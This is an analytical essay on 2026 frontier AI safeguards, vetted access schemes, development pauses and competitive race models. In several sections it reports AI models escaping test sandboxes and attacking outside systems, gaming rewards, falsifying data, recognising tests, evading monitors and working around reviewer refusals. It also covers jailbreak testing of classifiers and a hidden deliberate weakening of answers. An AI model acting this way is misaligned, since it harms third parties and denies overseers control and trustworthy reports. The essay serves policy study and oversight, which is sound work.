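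Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, but people then had to check each finding, report it and write a fix. The table shows how many serious flaws had reached each stage by 22 May. Some maintainers asked for findings before anyone had checked them, so the model's own estimate was the only evidence that 175 of the 530 flaws in the fourth row were serious.

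| Step | Number of serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reports a flaw it considers serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic check the finding | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 530 |
| Maintainers patch the flaw | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had fixed 6% (97 of 1,596), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

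In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, thought it strange that maintainers had patched so few, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

He has some support on the first point, since Epoch AI also found the model's lead in bug-finding unclear. But the case for restricting Mythos Preview depended more on its ability to turn flaws into attacks, where Epoch AI measured a substantial lead. Anthropic's May report had already addressed his other two points. The software industry usually keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that maintainers can repair it, and Anthropic had only recently reported the flaws to them. Anthropic had probably also missed some patches that maintainers released without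 an announcement. Many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. These are good reasons for withholding details in May, though they become weaker as the 90-day periods expire.

Repairs went faster where companies could fix their own code. In three weeks, customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws through Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool. That was far more than the number of finished repairs Anthropic could count from its open-source work with Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Open-source projects lacked people to check and fix the flaws, and a longer restriction would have helped them only if someone also provided that labour. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of usage credits, partly to help volunteers patch flaws and automate the work.

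Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a well-staffed defender could do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who said in November that each new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mozilla found bugs at roughly twice the rate with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1.

### Deciding that the safeguards were ready

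On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated this on 2 June. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, which makes rapid progress more believable. But Anthropic had never said what result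 would count as success, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had improved that week or Anthropic had become more willing to accept their faults.

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for risky work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags something, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, but a biologist often would, because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Since April, Anthropic had become less sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough.

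Anthropic offered several kinds of evidence that the safeguards worked:

- In an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.
- Professional testers also failed to find one for long hacking tasks, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test.
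- An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is less reassuring than it sounds, because if testers like these found one every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in that time. Criminals can easily spend 330 hours on something so valuable. Skill also matters more than time, as AISI showed when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. AISI's partial success with Fable 5 therefore deserves more weight than the bounty results. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could notice and stop them before anyone used them widely, and did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable.

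Researchers at Amazon soon found a smaller gap. They got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Their report led to the export order of 12 June. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It said the technique had only got the model to do routine defensive work that the classifiers were blocking as a precaution.

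If so, the Amazon researchers exposed an imperfect filter but gave attackers little help. Anthropic still trained a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work.

### What stayed restricted

The general public could now use most of the model's abilities, but not its strongest cyber skills. The restriction has since loosened in steps.

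| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for everyone; Mythos 5 for existing partners |
| 21 August | Customers on Claude Enterprise plans can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |
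| 9 November | Fable 5.2 for everyone, with fewer blocked requests; Mythos 5.2 by application |

After the July relaunch, Anthropic published an account of its cyber safeguards. According to the account, Fable 5 should refuse work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, but allow ordinary debugging and repairs. It should also refuse penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. This work is legitimate, but a classifier can't verify that a user has permission. Anthropic says it will block such requests until it has better ways of limiting them to people it knows are trustworthy.

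Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding bugs that other widely available models would miss, but not bugs that those models would also find. This applies the idea of marginal risk to single requests, and it has the same weakness, because Fable 5 can become more permissive each time a rival model improves.

The August change instead limited how customers could use the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting a user steer the model directly. Claude Security customers choose code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. The list could still help an attacker who submitted someone else's code, so the tool is only for code that the customer owns.

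Pogorelec reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1 in early use, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, but fewer blocks could also mean that the classifier misses more dangerous requests. Only tests with requests known to be harmful can show whether it does.

### Uninvited users and hidden limits

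The restriction failed on its first day. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online chat got into Mythos Preview on 7 April and was still using it regularly two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence so far that Anthropic itself was affected. This wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the intruders from journalists.

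The group was reportedly interested mainly in gathering information about unreleased models, and access by a handful of curious people is far less dangerous than a general release. But they could as easily have been criminals. The risk grows with every recipient, as it did with LLaMA's weights. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one intrusion would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. However, Anthropic can cut off an intruder's access, so the harm depends largely on how quickly it notices.

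Vetting users also doesn't change how the model behaves. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. AISI was as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could hope for, but it had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without cyber safeguards to see what it could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses this alongside three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Vetted users therefore need a secure environment for running a model without safeguards, and some may need help to build one.

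The angriest complaints concerned a restriction in the public model. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI, such as designing the systems used to train it. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card but did not tell users which answers it affected. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the policy, and Fable 5 now refuses such requests openly or passes them to a weaker model with a notice.

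The advantage of a hidden limit is that people trying to get around it can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. But a researcher whose experiment fails also can't tell whether the idea was bad or the limit made the model perform worse. That could corrupt honest research, including safety research, and it gives every customer a reason to doubt the product. The Batch objected even to the visible version, on the grounds that Anthropic was stopping customers from building competing technology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this limit that it doesn't have in blocking ransomware, so it owes users a better explanation of the danger.

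### Designing a vetted scheme

A developer first has to decide whether it is vetting people for access to the model or for an exemption from its safeguards. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model for vetted defenders. Axios describes an arrangement much like Anthropic's later one, in which only vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners get unrestricted access. Because GPT-5.4 was already on sale, OpenAI was vetting people only for the exemption, while Anthropic was vetting them for any use of Mythos Preview. A company that wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary programming therefore had to wait.

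Ordinary users lose much less under OpenAI's design, but it is only as safe as the public version's safeguards. If those fail, anyone can use the restricted abilities without applying. Withholding the whole model makes sense when it is much more capable than earlier models and the safeguards are unproven. Anthropic moved to something like OpenAI's design once it trusted its classifiers.

The choice of whom to admit depends partly on how many people each defender protects. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its June partners could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large suppliers, whose patches also reach small organisations that couldn't use the model themselves, but it can leave some sectors underrepresented. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had too few participants from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it chose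 many of the June partners to correct this. Existing customers and business partners are the easiest to invite, so a developer could reduce the delay in reaching essential sectors by listing them before it invites anyone.

Choosing organisations by hand also becomes impractical. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need advanced cyber tools. It announced access for about 200 organisations in the first two months, and at that pace admitting even 100,000 would take more than 80 years. Most defenders will have to rely on standard applications for access, or on products like Claude Security that give them results without direct access to the model.

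The April intruders apparently got in through a supplier, so developers need to check more than an applicant's identity. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. A developer should apply the same requirements to contractors and its own suppliers. It should also match access to the job. A team that only sorts and confirms reported flaws does not need a model that will write attacks, and Anthropic's three levels allow for such differences.

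Logs let a developer notice misuse by vetted users. In June, Anthropic began to keep all business traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It did this because some attacks are visible only across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to record every time an employee looked at it. Thirty days is enough to catch an attack in progress but may be too short to investigate one that the victim discovers months later.

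Some security teams can't let a supplier keep their data. For them, Anthropic is preparing a system that stores the records on the customer's own computers and monitors them automatically. Until it is ready, some vetted customers who already had a zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms. These customers have the least restricted model and leave the fewest records, so they should face the strictest checks before they get access.

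Anthropic handled the condition for ending the restriction least well. In April it named the right requirement, but left itself free to decide when that requirement had been met. A developer could instead announce in advance that it will release the guarded model once named outside experts have attacked the safeguards for a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It could also commit to publishing the experts' findings either way. It should also say what it will do if a rival releases an equivalent model first. The remaining limits on Mythos need a separate condition, because they depend on telling legitimate security workers from criminals, and stronger classifiers alone can't do that.

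## Slowing development as well as release: OpenAI's Astra

Vetting users and releasing a model in stages limit what outsiders can do with it, but neither prevents damage the model does while the developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, so no release policy would have prevented it.

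OpenAI then slowed the training of Astra, a different model that was not involved in the breach. During the same weeks, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

### How a model can do harm before release

Testers measure how well a model can hack by switching off its safeguards and giving it something to attack. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Staff also missed earlier signs. One team saw unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't realise how much it mattered.

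Training can also make a model more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so if it can succeed by cheating, the training teaches it to cheat. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 exercises it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. A developer that finds such faults in its exercises has a reason to stop training until it has fixed them, because more training may strengthen the habit of cheating.

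Restraint during development has an advantage over a delayed release because rivals can't undo it. If a company keeps its model from breaking into a hospital's network during a test, it has prevented that break-in no matter what its rivals release.

A pause can prevent much less harm than the controls built during it, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that training under the old controls carries a 1% chance each month of an escape that costs outsiders $2 billion. Better controls take a month to build and cut the monthly chance to 0.2%, which prevents $192 million of expected harm over the following year. But the company could build them while it continued training, so the pause itself prevents only the $20 million of expected harm from the month of building. A pause is worth more if the engineers would otherwise be too busy to finish the controls, and it costs less if the company stops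 only its riskiest work.

### What OpenAI paused and what it continued

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it can't rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity; pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a continuing hold on its largest planned run |
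| 26 August | Publishes its account of the Hugging Face breach, with the largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Confirms Astra as its first Critical model |
| 3 September | Begins a phased release |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. By 1 September, experts had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

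The slowdown began before anyone applied that label. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two longer pauses. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It held back its largest run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

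Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and product work. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly called the pause "narrower than the word implies". But OpenAI kept it narrow partly to see how models behaved in small runs before starting a large one. Many Astra projects were also still on hold in mid-August until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first.

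### What the new controls cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model as opposed to adjusting its weights. Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a whole training run, about 10% if half of the run's computing power goes to inference that OpenAI has to monitor.

OpenAI spoke of "great cost" but didn't give a total. Experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the computing needed to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the diverted staff and delayed research, which probably cost much more.

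The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That response is quick enough for a breach like July's, which developed over days, but perhaps not for a faster one. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. Anthropic built a tool for its own tests that blocks a suspicious action before the model can complete it.

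The precautions also burden customers. OpenAI warned that similar monitoring of the released model would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### The evidence for resuming

OpenAI had to show that criminals couldn't easily use Astra for attacks and that the model would stay within limits when nobody was trying to misuse it.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has other filters around it. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that older models are expected to score low on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because the attacks were built to defeat those models. Attackers can also keep trying.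 If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, matching Astra's failure rate in the test, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

Refusals also say little about the danger that appeared in July, since nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. These tests are more relevant:

| Behaviour in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked nearby systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
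| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around other warnings or barriers | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 73 of 54,218 tasks | 34 of 54,218 tasks |

Outside testing by AISI was less reassuring. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in two of 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but a developer can't foresee every limit it needs to state. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would make the same attacks in a real one.

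Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

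OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway because the company relies mainly on the model's alignment and uses monitoring as a backup. However, OpenAI judged the simulated coding work by reading the models' reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less down. The test with nearby systems doesn't have this weakness because an attack on them would be visible in the model's actions.

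OpenAI published less evidence for restarting the large training run than for releasing Astra. In mid-August it said smaller runs would first provide more evidence of alignment. When it announced the restart, it said the new requirements were in place but did not report what the smaller runs had shown.

### Anthropic's case against a general pause

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company held that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. But it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were already heavily using an unreleased model that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5.

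thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the reasoning. Anthropic thinks its models are poor at pursuing harmful plans without revealing them, and that a widespread tendency to cause harm would have shown up in training or tests. It expects monitoring and security to stop most of the rarer lapses before they become catastrophic. If all this is right, a general pause would gain little.

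Anthropic had also done some of the work earlier. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning exercises for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the exercises. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. The two companies also applied different rules, as OpenAI had a cyber threshold that Astra appeared to have crossed, while Anthropic did not treat cyberattacks as a core risk in its report.

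The weakness in Anthropic's argument is that it depends on the safeguards working as described. Anthropic discovered the three break-ins by Claude models only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, that this review had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, lasting eleven months, that Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report. These lapses show that Anthropic could overlook a failure for months, though not that its models were about to cause a catastrophe.

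The contrast with OpenAI was also smaller than it had looked. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning exercises on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI had given much the same reasons for its own pause.

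Stopping only the riskiest exercises makes sense when a company knows which ones they are. But Anthropic admitted that its spring security work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, and the incidents happened there. OpenAI's hold on its largest run was less targeted, but it depended less on predicting where the next failure would occur.

### Keeping a rule or exceeding the norm

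Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, its Preparedness Framework required it to slow down. Most of the policies that METR compared also set conditions for halting development, so OpenAI did roughly what most of its peers had said they would do.

OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A written rule is weak evidence of a norm until a company follows it to its own disadvantage. In its statements on Astra, OpenAI also did not invoke a clause in its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

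Part of OpenAI's slowdown went further than the Critical rule required. The company tied its two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, and its staff were talking publicly about slowing research two days before it announced its concerns about Astra. This part of the slowdown was a modest safety margin, and it looks less exceptional because Anthropic also paused in the same weeks.

OpenAI also began rewriting the framework during the slowdown. The changes it described, such as earlier safeguards and more monitoring, would make the rules stricter. thezvi warns that companies will adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks it should be much harder to change a rule in response to a pending event. A developer could tighten its rules immediately but wait until after the release to loosen any.

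### Whether four weeks was enough

OpenAI didn't say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the 27 days between the first warning and the release don't show how long the delay was. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. Writing before the release, thezvi thought that both companies' decisions about what to release and when had seemed good so far.

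Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdowns at both companies a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that they were ad hoc and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's stronger isolation is such a control, so he may have been too harsh on that point. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* was more dismissive, saying both companies were mostly just talking about guardrails while development continued.

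Four weeks was probably long enough for much of the engineering. A company with OpenAI's resources can isolate its systems and extend its monitoring in that time, and OpenAI kept some work on hold until the new controls covered it. But outsiders didn't have enough time to check the results. Apollo had only three days, and AISI could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

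The outside investigation of the July breach was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings staff had missed in May. METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

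OpenAI could have lengthened the stage in which only selected organisations had Astra, allowing more time for testing without keeping the model from everyone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that this limited launch also gave the company time to add computing capacity. Another two weeks could have given Apollo more than five times as long with the model, and AISI might have finished its tests before the public got access.

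## How competition shortens the margin

Two more weeks of testing would have given Apollo longer with Astra, but also given OpenAI's competitors two weeks to win over its customers. A careful company loses more by waiting if its rivals don't wait too, so companies can end up testing less than they would all prefer.

### Two companies and one market

Suppose two companies have each built a similar model, using invented figures for illustration. Each can ship now, with a 4% chance that its model causes a serious accident, or finish testing first, which cuts the chance to 1%. The market is worth 100. If both ship at the same time, they get 50 each. If one ships first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. An accident costs the company that caused it 200.

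A company that ships alone can therefore expect 70 minus 4% of 200, or 62. The table shows what one company can expect in each case.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 48 | 28 |
| Company ships now | 62 | 42 |

The company earns 14 more by shipping, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both ship and expect 42 each, although they would expect 48 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

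AI executives describe their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They may well be right, but this belief is also convenient for companies that want to move quickly.

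The dilemma depends on the 20 of extra sales a company gains by shipping alone and the 6 that the three extra percentage points of risk cost it. Waiting becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, only if an accident costs the company more than about 667 or the head start is worth less than 6. The companies' payoffs don't include harm to outsiders, so both would ship even if their haste did more expected harm than the whole market is worth.

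Real companies choose how long to test, so competition usually shortens a safety margin before it removes one. Suppose the first week of testing removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, and each later week removes half as much as the one before. If an accident costs the company 200, the first four weeks of testing save it an expected 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. A company without rivals loses only 0.2 for each week it delays release, so it would test for four weeks. It would test for two weeks if rivals took customers worth 1 a week, and for only one if they took customers worth 2 a week.

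Competition is only part of the reason AI companies hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two other causes. Companies value early profits more than later ones, and each ignores some of the danger it creates for others. The preference for early profits would make even a monopolist hurry a little.

### A race with one winner

In the two-company game, the slower company keeps 30% of the market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed a harsher race, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins outright.

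Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

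By cutting its safety slightly, a team improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its choice, these effects balance. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Adding teams lowers s, because each team is then less likely to win and has less to lose by taking risks.

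The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1). It sets μ = 2, so differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

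Enmity matters a great deal too. Halving it cuts the 60% in the first row to 20%.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know more about one another. If they can see one another's capabilities, the leader has to take risks unless it is far ahead of the second team. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks. More teams usually mean more danger, but in this second case they can mean less, because a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

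These results depend on three assumptions: there is only one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and the teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. The first assumption probably matters most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a nearly as strong version of it and finds conditions in which companies rush to deploy even though they expect to lose on average by doing so, because coming second seems worse.

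Several AI companies in 2026 sell similar models, and customers can switch between them, so the companies aren't competing for a single prize. But a lead is still valuable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) calculates that if a company moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equally capable rivals, its market share would rise from 27% to 46%. If it fell behind by the same amount, its share would drop to 14%. Relative to an even split, these changes are larger than those in the two-company game.

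The same work suggests that a lead is brief. In its simulated market, a company typically responds to a rival's release within one or two months if a release costs less than 1% of annual revenue, and within five or six months if it costs 4% to 6%. I would therefore rely on Armstrong and colleagues for the direction of the effects, but not for the percentages.

### When everyone shares the disaster

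In the two-company game, each company bears the losses only from its own accidents, but a large enough disaster would hurt the whole industry. Suppose that any early launch exposes both companies to the 4% risk, and that each loses 1,000 if a disaster happens.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 40 | −10 |
| Company ships now | 30 | 10 |

Now the company does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or shipping. Neither company wants to break a joint delay, but each has to trust the other to keep to it.

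Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in *Racing to Ruin*. They study two companies whose development work could trigger a disaster that permanently ends profits for both. If the risk is low compared with the profits from a better model, each keeps going whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

How far the companies go before stopping depends on how strongly customers favour the leader. In one of the paper's examples, if being ahead doesn't win market share, the companies stop by the time the hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives, reaches 0.3. If being ahead does win market share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

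These limits hold when each company can immediately see that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until the disaster happens. Information therefore mostly helps here, because a company can stop when it sees its rival stop. It does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, where the teams can't respond to what they learn. But a company that expects to hear quickly when its rival stops may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

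*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research progresses at a steady rate. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. The longer a company can develop a model in secret, the harder restraint becomes, because the company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

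That last result matters for a developer that delays a release but keeps using and improving the model internally. The delay looks like restraint to the public, but a competitor may think the developer is building a lead of unknown size. A developer that wants its caution to reduce competitive pressure should therefore also disclose something about its internal models.

### The company that falls behind

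Both of those papers are about the speed of development, while Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models the release date. In the paper, a system gets better and safer the longer a company works on it, but the first company to release takes most of the market. In the main example, the first company takes 70%, and Qi concludes that both companies will release at time 0.38, whereas a company without rivals would wait until 2.40.

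That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's payoffs. A company that releases at 0.38 together with its rival gets half the market with a poor model. It would earn 40% more by letting the rival release first and waiting until 2.40 to release a good model. The assumptions therefore support an outcome in which one company releases hastily and the other waits.

The follower can be patient only because its share is fixed at 30% once it comes second. A real company in second place may keep losing customers every week, so it has a reason to hurry.

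An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

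Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, people facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had. They also tended to take more risks when behind, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Playing a simple game is very different from sitting on a company's board, but Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's release fits the pattern.

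### Chatbots that stayed inside

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Executives held it back because they feared it would harm the company's reputation and its search advertising business, which was worth more than $200 billion, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on ads, so Google had a commercial motive for caution as well as a safety motive.

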